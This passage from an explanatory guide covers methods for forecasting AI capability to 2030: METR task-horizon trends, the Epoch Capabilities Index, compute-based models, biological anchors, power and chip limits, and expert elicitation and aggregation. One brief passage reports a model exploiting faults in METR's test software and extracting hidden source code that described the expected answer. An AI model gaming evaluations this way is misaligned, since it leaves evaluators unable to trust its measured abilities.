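$$H(t)=H_0\times 2^{t/D}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log_2 H(t)=\log_2 H_0+\frac{t}{D}$$

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line that rises by one unit per doubling. The forecaster plots the logarithm of each record against its date and fits the line that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If the slope is 0.005 doublings a day, the doubling time $D$ is 200 days.

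Software will also report an interval for the doubling time, which reflects how far the points scatter around the line. The interval doesn't cover the forecaster's decisions, such as which year to start from, which tests to include and whether to assume the line is straight. Over four or five years, these decisions usually matter more than the scatter.

### METR's task horizon at the end of 2030

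METR's task horizon illustrates the problem well. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that its growth might have sped up since 2024.

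In January 2026, METR (2026) published three doubling times that differ only in the year the trend starts. There are 1,698 days between 8 May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart, and the end of 2030. The table's last column starts from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considered reliable at the time, and treats a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Models released since | Doubling time (days) | Doublings by the end of 2030 | Horizon multiplied by | 16 hours becomes |
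|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 8.6 | 400 | 3 working years |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 13.0 | 8,000 | 65 working years |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 19.2 | 590,000 | 4,700 working years |

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives growth multiples from 60,000 down to 1,500, a 40-fold range. Moving the trend's starting year from 2019 to 2024 changes the multiple by a factor of almost 1,500.

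The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. METR had just expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. This alone raises the multiple for 2030 from about 1,200 to 8,000. With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, so the line between them became steeper although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

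The figures have changed slightly since then. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and Poleg, a writer who charts METR's results file, now gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Shortening the doubling time by only eight or nine days raises the slowest multiple from 400 to about 520.

The line from 2019 covers the longest period but includes models such as GPT-2, which could hardly do any of the tasks. The line from 2024 reflects how companies train models now, but it covers only two years, and part of the speed-up may come from companies moving computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), a shift they can't keep repeating. The 2023 line seems the most defensible compromise, but a forecaster should still show the other two because the data don't rule them out.

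She also has to decide whether the doubling time will stay constant. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. With a first doubling of 130.8 days starting in May 2026, the horizon would become infinite in December 2029. With a first doubling of 196.5 days, it would do so in September 2031, after the forecast ends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that steady exponential growth fitted the data to March 2025 much better than either linear growth or growth that becomes infinite by a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

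### What the task horizon leaves out

A horizon of 65 working years is hard to interpret. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each must be a single piece of work that can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Few projects that would take one person decades meet this description, so the number is better read as a horizon far beyond what the tests can measure.

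Suitable test tasks ran out long before that point. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the rest were estimates. In June, METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had exploited faults in the test software more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

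The human times are also uncertain, but METR treats them as exact and leaves out people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 130.8 days, an error of that size in the starting level shifts the whole path by only about five months, but even a 10% error in the doubling time puts the multiple for 2030 anywhere from about 3,600 to 22,000. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also bias the doubling time.

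A larger problem is that success on these tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's human testers are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's full day of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for sharing the chart as if it showed that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

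The best data on real work come from the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The benchmark trend predicts horizons 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows the material can be up to ten times faster than its testers. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

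Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. It reports that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at a fixed low success rate more than doubled in seven months. This is at least as fast as the long-run METR trend. Progress at 80% reliability can be slower, because a few kinds of work that agents nearly always fail lower the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code to run finished models.

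*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a report on the update in MIT Technology Review. It describes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, and continued exponential growth for some abilities. Models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. A forecast begun now should take its starting level and doubling time from the new tasks, because mixing them with the January figures could show growth that never happened.

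### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a steadier trend

The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by 14 or 15 points a year. From 8 May 2026 to the end of 2030, this would add about 65 points at the lower rate and 70 at the higher one. The five-point difference equals only four months of progress, which makes the ECI look far more predictable than the task horizon.

Part of this steadiness comes from the scale. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the task horizon at 80% reliability. By that rule, 65 points equal 13 doublings and 70 points equal 14, so the small difference on the index is a factor of two in the horizon. A rise of 14 or 15 points a year then implies a doubling time of 122 to 130 days. That is very close to METR's figure since 2023, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both measures use many of the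 same models and the same kinds of test.

The main challenge to the steady trend comes from Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks. METR published their results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the rate rose from about 15 to about 29 points a year, and that other assumptions about question difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate.

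A gain of 29 points a year through 2030 would add 135 points, or 27 doublings of the horizon, which multiplies it by more than 130 million. Nobody should use that number in a plan, but it shows what happens when a forecaster fits a line to a single fast year.

Commentators disagree about whether that year belongs in a forecast of the world frontier. Naam points out that Anthropic started behind and was partly catching up, which wouldn't move the frontier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that released models alone could show a single step up at Mythos with no change of slope, but he argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A forecast could reasonably keep 14 or 15 points a year as its main path and project a faster one separately, stating the reason for the faster path.

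### From spending to capability

An input model starts further back. A company spends money on chips, runs them for some months to train a model, and gets a better model if its methods are good. For a single training run,

$$C = N\times F\times U\times T$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of chips, $F$ is the number of operations each chip can do per second, $U$ is the fraction of that speed the engineers achieve, and $T$ is the time in seconds. A run on 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 40% of the speed achieved over 90 days, comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

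Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Forecasters multiply training compute by this gain, called algorithmic efficiency, to get "effective compute". They then need a rule that connects effective compute to capability.

Each step in the extrapolation from spending to capability can fail. More money buys few extra chips when memory makers are sold out, and a company may use most of its chips to serve customers or run experiments. Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. The step from effective compute to capability is the least reliable, because effective compute predicts how well a model guesses the next word far better than it predicts whether the model can run a project.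 Companies also now use a lot of compute to let trained models reason at length, which the formula leaves out.

The chain is still useful because, unlike a straight line through past scores, it can estimate what would happen if one input slowed. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. The compute needed for a given level of performance has halved every eight months, which is equivalent to about 2.8-fold growth a year, so effective compute has grown roughly 13-fold a year. If that growth produced 14.5 ECI points a year, each tenfold rise added about 13 points. If money or power ran short and training compute only doubled each year, the index would rise by about 10 points a year. By the end of 2030 it would be some 21 points below the old trend, or about a year and a half behind. But the calculation assumes that methods would improve just as fast with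 less compute for experiments, which is probably too optimistic.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Earlier forecasters had compared computers with the brain, and Cotra turned that comparison into a full probability calculation.

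She began by estimating the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods. A brain may do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over a person's first 30 years. All the brain activity in the evolution of animals might come to 10⁴¹ operations. Her estimates for training a neural network about as capable as a brain fell between these two "anchors", and she gave them most of the weight. She then projected chip prices, budgets and algorithmic efficiency to find when somebody could afford the training run. In 2022 she moved her middle estimate from about 2050 to about 2040.

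Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use their operations so differently that we can't estimate the needs of one from the other. He also thought that the key methods had not yet been invented and that nobody could project their efficiency. The anchors differ by up to 17 powers of ten, which gives his objection some force. Cotra could reply that a very wide estimate is still better than none, and that evolution provides a rough upper limit.

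Her treatment of algorithmic efficiency has held up worst. She assumed that better methods would halve the required compute every two or three years. Halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 16 over a decade, while halving every eight months, as Ho estimates, cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. If his estimate is anywhere near right, this input changes the result more than most of her assumptions about the brain.

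### Limits from power, chips and data

In Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues addressed the narrower question of how large a training run will be physically possible by the end of the decade. They estimated each limit separately, as the number of operations a training run could use.

| Limit | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
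| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is the tightest constraint, and the authors concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, estimated that the largest run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, about as much as 4 to 16 large nuclear reactors produce. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4 in July 2025 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so training compute would have to grow about threefold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. If it kept growing at the recent pace of four- to fivefold a year, the largest run would need more power than the middle estimate for 2030, so growth will quite likely slow somewhat before then even if investors keep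 paying.

The data limit has the widest range, mostly because it is uncertain how much images and video can substitute for text. Models can also generate their own practice problems where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, but this is much harder in subjects without a clear right answer. Companies might choose not to scale up training as far as these limits allow, since such runs would cost far more than any so far. A drop in revenue could stop them long before a shortage of electricity did.

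### AI that speeds up AI research

Epoch AI's estimates of physical limits leave out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In the project's model, growth in effective compute makes AI better at coding and later at choosing experiments. This speeds up research, which raises algorithmic efficiency and makes effective compute grow faster.

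How far this loop runs depends on $r$, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling then comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows again. Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software fall on both sides of 1, so the most dramatic feature of the forecast depends on a number that is poorly known.

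The model also needs a starting point, which it defines as the moment when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. It used to set the effective compute required for this with METR's task horizon, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges huge weaknesses in that method, because it isn't clear which horizon corresponds to replacing the engineers, or whether any finite one does. The update prefers to track how much AI speeds up coding. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and projects the remainder. If engineers now work at twice their old speed and the threshold were 17 times (an invented figure), the remainder would have to double four times, from 1 to 16.

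That makes it very important to measure the speed-up accurately. Anthropic employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer.

Even if the employees are right, a 12-fold gain in their own work need not speed up progress 12-fold. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic came from AI, which means that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest alone, the overall gain is

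$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/12}$$

This equals 1.7 when $f$ is a little under one half. With that share fixed, even infinitely fast AI could not quite double the overall pace. A larger speedup therefore depends on whether AI can take over the remaining work, such as deciding what to study or waiting for experiments to finish. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

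In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's estimate that AI good enough to replace a company's whole research staff would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

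Critics think the evidence is too weak to support so large a change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra herself wants far more concrete evidence. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but the public version omits the supporting data. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The test-design results from November are another reason for doubt, because designing good tests is part of AI research. A planner should treat the feedback loop as a real possibility for 2027–2030, but not base a central forecast on it while outsiders can't check the key evidence.

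### The chain for one country

For a single country, the forecaster has to add up the computing power its developers can use: the chips they already own, plus domestic output, legal imports and smuggled chips, plus what they rent abroad, minus the old chips they retire. The forecaster should express each quantity as the equivalent number of one standard chip. The host country's forecast will also include the rented chips, so adding the two countries' totals would count them twice.

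The table shows an invented country that owns the equivalent of 1 million standard chips at the end of 2026 and rents another 300,000 abroad. It imports 300,000 a year and makes 400,000 in 2027, and its output grows 50% a year after that. For simplicity, the country retires no chips. The last column assumes that methods improve threefold a year.

| Case | Chips at the end of 2030 | Effect on when the country reaches a given capability |
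|---|---|---|
| As described | 5.75 million | none |
| Output doubles every year | 8.5 million | about 3 months earlier |
| Output grows 20% a year | 4.65 million | about 2 months later |
| No imports or renting from 2027 | 4.25 million | 2 to 3 months later |

Losing a quarter of its chips delays this country surprisingly little, because effective compute more than quadruples every year, mostly through better methods. In this calculation, losing access to foreign methods delays it far more. If its developers could then improve their own methods by only 50% a year, after four years they would have one sixteenth of the effective compute they would otherwise have had, which would put them almost two years behind.

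Real cases fit the chain badly, however. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the training compute. Progress in methods at threefold a year accounts for a factor of 1.7 over the half-year between them, which leaves a factor of 50 unexplained. Some of it may be error in the Grok 4 figure or compute wasted at xAI, and some may come from training on other models' answers. Whatever the causes, a forecast of Kimi's score based on the chips of its developer, Moonshot, would have been far too low.

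Copied methods may also be less useful to a country with few chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help large training runs more than small ones. A company that copies such a method but trains a smaller model will benefit less.

Domestic chip output needs its own estimate, which should cover fast memory and specialised packaging as well as processors, because the scarcest of the three limits how many AI chips a country can make. A country with processors for a million chips but memory for 400,000 can make only 400,000. Imports and rented compute depend mostly on other governments' decisions, so they belong in conditional forecasts. The share of chips used for training also needs a separate estimate, because it may fall as more people use AI.

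Published methods and the level of the world frontier don't need a separate forecast for each country. To forecast a country's AI capability, it is usually safer to start from the world trend and subtract a lag than to build up from the country's own chips. The chip-based estimate can then be used to check the lag. If the country's projected chip stock falls further and further behind the leader's, the forecaster has reason to expect the lag to grow.

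## Asking experts and forecasters

No data series shows how far China's lag would grow if its chip stock fell further behind, or how likely the US government is to change its export rules before 2030. To estimate numbers like these, a forecaster has to ask people for their judgement, a process researchers call elicitation. The forecaster chooses a panel, writes the questions, collects probabilities, shows the panellists each other's reasons, asks them again and combines the answers.

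### Choosing the panel

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates for the automation of human work, and were more certain of them, than those at the two general conferences. The paper also describes a survey by Toby Walsh in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2065 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while readers of an online article about a poker-playing program gave 2039.

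AI Impacts keeps its invitations vague so that interest in the subject doesn't affect who responds. According to its *FAQ*, it also offered $50 for its 2023 survey and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in the six venues it covered. About 15% took part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, so few people left because they disliked the questions. Some may have ignored the invitation for reasons connected with their opinions.

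The Forecasting Research Institute picks the members of its LEAP panel by hand. The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. A panel chosen this way can't show what AI researchers in general believe, but because the same people answer every month, the institute can eventually find out who is accurate.

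The experts' professions have made little difference to their answers. When the institute compared the four groups on its early questions, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Adding more economists to a panel is therefore unlikely to change its median much.

Past accuracy is a better reason to choose a forecaster, but someone who needs a forecast for 2036 can't wait to see who was right. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other signs of skill, including how people behave while forecasting and how their answers compare with other people's. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked their respondents four questions about events due within about three years, such as whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019. Such questions take little effort to ask, but four are far too few to separate skill from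 luck.

### Wording the question

The 2016 survey of AI researchers randomly assigned respondents to give either dates or probabilities, so its results show how much wording can matter. The table lists some of the medians AI Impacts published.

| Event | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a stated period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 40 | 30% within 40 years |
| AI can do a surgeon's job | 30 | 20% within 20 years, 50% within 50 |
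| A song good enough for the US top forty | 10 | 27.5% within 10 years, 50% within 20 |
| AI can do a truck driver's job | 10 | 50% within 10 years |
| A convincing imitation of a new Taylor Swift song | 10 | 60% within 10 years |

People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing said in 40 years, but people asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. For the top-forty song, the 50% date was 10 years away in the first group's answers and 20 years away in the second's. But the two groups agreed about truck drivers at ten years, and the group that gave probabilities was slightly more optimistic about the Taylor Swift song. Only about 20 people answered each version of the song questions, so some of these differences may be noise.

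Nobody has shown which version of the question gives better forecasts. Asking for a year may encourage people to assume that the event will happen, while offering periods of 10, 20 and 50 years may make 50 years seem like a reasonable wait. The safest practice is to use both versions and report both results. With a small panel, the forecaster can also show each person their two answers and ask them to resolve any conflict.

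Describing the same achievement in terms of tasks or jobs had an even larger effect. The median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away for machines that could do every task, and 90 years away for machines that could do every occupation. Among people who gave probabilities, the chance within 20 years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations. The order of the questions may explain part of the difference. Before the question about full automation, respondents in the occupations group had estimated when four jobs would be automated and named one they expected to be among the last. Thinking about a job that is so hard to automate may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

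The survey also tried an indirect question. It asked how long people had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the subfield had covered in that time. If someone has worked for $t$ years and the subfield has covered a fraction $f$, the same pace implies a further

$$t\times\frac{1-f}{f}$$

years. Ten years of work and 20% of the distance would leave 40 years. This avoids asking for a date, but it assumes steady progress and relies on a fraction that nobody can measure.

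The format of the answer can also affect estimates for very unlikely events. In a 2023 study of extinction risks, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of dying by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts doubts that the effect would appear widely, and has seen it reported only once. Still, anyone asking for the chance of a war that destroys a country's chip factories should try both formats.

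Country questions have further traps. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* repeats a prediction that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", and gives LMArena and Artificial Analysis as examples. A lenient grader could count Kimi K3's win in Arena's website category, while a strict one would want first place on an overall ranking for more than a few days. A better question for a panel would be:

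*On 31 December 2030, how many months will have passed since an American company first released a model that scored at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best model then available from a company based in mainland China? Use the latest edition of the index. If the Chinese model scores higher than every American one, give the Chinese lead as a negative number.*

The question should also name someone to decide the answer if Epoch AI stops publishing the index. Each panellist would give three values for the lag, with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the actual lag will be shorter. The forecaster could then ask separately for the chance that the lag will be under three months. A panellist who gave three months as her 10% value but now answers 25% has contradicted herself, and the forecaster should show her both answers before recording either.

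### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

A panel has limited time, so it should focus on questions whose answers would change the main forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about the risks of AI. The interviews produced 75 questions.

The idea works for a country forecast too. Suppose a panellist gives a 20% chance that China's lag will be under three months at the end of 2030. She thinks there is a 25% chance that Chinese factories will pass a certain chip output target by 2028. If they do, she would raise the 20% to 35%, and if they don't, she would lower it to 15%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%. Chip output is worth asking about because the answer would change her forecast. A question can be left out if no answer to it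 would move her from 20%.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, used a similar approach for the United States and China. Its *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) linked crowd forecasts to scenarios for 2025. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes one scenario with a tense balance between the two countries, one with a growing global AI industry and calmer relations, and one in which globalisation broke down and AI became more national. About 1,000 volunteers could forecast measurable signs of each, such as the level of trade between the two countries and the size of the US Defense Department's AI grants.

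The reason for this indirect approach, according to Axios, is that crowds forecast specific near-term events well but struggle with the broad questions policymakers care about. The weak point is the link between the sign and the scenario. For example, trade between the two countries could fall because of a recession, which would be little evidence that their AI industries were separating.

### What surveys, Delphi rounds, tournaments and platforms reward

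People put different amounts of effort into a forecast depending on what they get for it.

| Format | How it works | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Each person answers once, in private | Finishing; careful and careless answers usually earn the same |
| Delphi | People answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again | Taking other arguments seriously, but also moving towards the group |
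| Tournament | Organisers score probabilities and reward the best forecasters | Accuracy on questions that resolve before the prizes |
| Public platform | Anyone can forecast or trade, and can revise at any time | Accuracy and quick reactions to news on popular questions |

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s so that panellists could learn from each other without deferring to the most senior person in the room. RAND's 1964 report used the method and was the source of nearly all the expert forecasts that did so badly in Mullins's study. Delphi usually narrows the range of answers, which is an improvement only if panellists change their answers because of good arguments. A forecaster should therefore publish the answers from both rounds. If the median barely moves but the range halves, she should be cautious about reporting the narrower range.

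In a tournament with a proper scoring rule, people do best by reporting what they believe. That incentive weakens when the question resolves in 2036, because few people work hard for a prize ten years away. In a prediction market, a long wait also lowers the price of a contract. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in ten years is worth about 61 cents today even if the event is certain, and a four-year contract is worth about 82 cents. The price therefore understates the probability unless the platform pays interest.

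LEAP mixes these formats. Its respondents give reasons as well as numbers, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds. They take a median of 44 minutes to complete each survey, according to Murphy and colleagues, compared with about 15 minutes for AI Impacts' survey.

LEAP also asked its panellists in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale on which credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute compared only people who had answered both times, so changes in membership could not affect the result. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. These answers were much more stable than the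 HLMI dates in AI Impacts' surveys, but nine months is a short interval, and a ten-level scale leaves less room for change than a choice of year.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five panellists give 1%, 5%, 20%, 30% and 70% for the chance that China's lag will be under three months at the end of 2030. There are three common ways to turn these into one number: the median, the ordinary mean of the probabilities and the mean of log-odds. To take the mean of log-odds, the forecaster converts each probability $p_i$ into the logarithm of its odds, averages those, and converts the result back:

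$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if the most sceptical panellist says 0.1% instead of 1%.

| Method | Combined probability | If the lowest answer is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of log-odds | 14.4% | 9.6% |
| Median | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Mean of probabilities | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The mean of log-odds gives heavy weight to extreme probabilities. This helps if the sceptic has relevant knowledge, such as a Chinese company's real chip supply, but hurts if she simply tends to give low numbers. An answer of exactly 0% would make the combined forecast zero whatever the others said. The ordinary mean barely changes if one answer drops from 1% to 0.1%, and its Brier score is never worse than the panellists' average Brier score. The median is resistant to careless answers at either end, but it doesn't reflect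 how far away the other answers are.

The median is a sensible default for combining forecasts from a panel of mixed quality. The mean of log-odds makes more sense for a small group of careful forecasters with different sources of information. Some forecasters also move the combined answer further from 50%, reasoning that people with separate pieces of evidence should jointly be more confident than each is alone. This adjustment is hard to justify for AI experts who mostly read the same papers.

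Dates are harder to average than probabilities because a few people give very distant ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when broadly capable AI systems would be able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. For a 50% chance of this, the median answer was 50 years away and the mean was 106. Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers took to mean "never". A median can include these answers by ranking "never" after every date, but calculating a mean requires leaving them out, which makes the group look more optimistic than it is.

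Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. If one panellist expects a lag of 2 to 6 months and another expects 10 to 14, this method gives 6 to 10 months, which neither thinks likely. Averaging their whole probability distributions keeps both possibilities and gives a much wider range.

Readers also confuse disagreement between panellists with each panellist's own uncertainty. The experts disagreed widely when LEAP asked whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. An example of a typical expert's own uncertainty is the forecast for the value per employee of leading AI companies in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. Murphy and colleagues find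 that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts. A planner who sees only the spread of panellists' median forecasts will therefore think the future is more certain than the panellists do.

### Questions that nobody can settle for decades

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't work when the outcome won't be known for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards skilled forecasters for predicting each other's judgements, so the organiser can pay them within weeks. The method depends on forecasters expecting each other to be thoughtful, so that their best guess about the group is also their best guess about the world. If they all expect the others to repeat a popular mistake, they are rewarded for repeating it too.

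LEAP uses a related substitute, the future opinion of its own panel. In spring 2026 it asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave 80%, as did the superforecasters. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters gave a 50% chance by 2047.

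The 2050 date often quoted as the experts' forecast for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, so a 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption means only about a 40% chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, interpolating linearly between the published points. These figures are approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different people. LEAP plans to run only until 2028, so someone would have to assemble another panel to settle the question.

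### The dispute over "rapid progress"

LEAP's first round described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

The question had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each version as the best match for what had happened. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

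Suppose a panellist expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 15% to choose it if progress is not rapid. If she gives rapid progress a probability of $p$, she should expect a share of $0.80p+0.15(1-p)$. An answer of 23% then implies a $p$ of about 12%. If she expects 60% and 5% instead, the same answer implies about 33%. Her answer is sure to match her own probability only if she expects the whole panel to choose correctly.

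The institute accepted the criticism and changed the text, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid version. It defended the question, arguing that votes can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. One of the report's authors also argued that several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings.

The correction makes the sentence accurate, but the experts' probabilities remain unknown. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question and given his own probability, so the 23% probably mixes answers to two questions. Asking panellists for their own probability, and then separately for the expected vote, would have avoided the problem. The later question about AGI is better because respondents give a probability, although that probability still includes the chance that the panel will judge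 wrongly.

Critics also objected that even the slow version included a lot of progress. In that version, by 2030 AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. People who expected less progress had no option that matched their view. The institute replied that they could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some respondents thought the slow version had already arrived. Both points are fair, but a vote for "slow" could therefore come from someone who expects almost nothing to change or from someone who thinks AI is already very capable.

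A later LEAP result drew a similar complaint. In February 2026 the institute published a blog post summarising when superforecasters expected AI to beat them on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the post left out nuance in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because its business depends on human superforecasters, but in both cases anyone using a panel's number should first read the exact question and the full spread of answers.

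### Panels for one country

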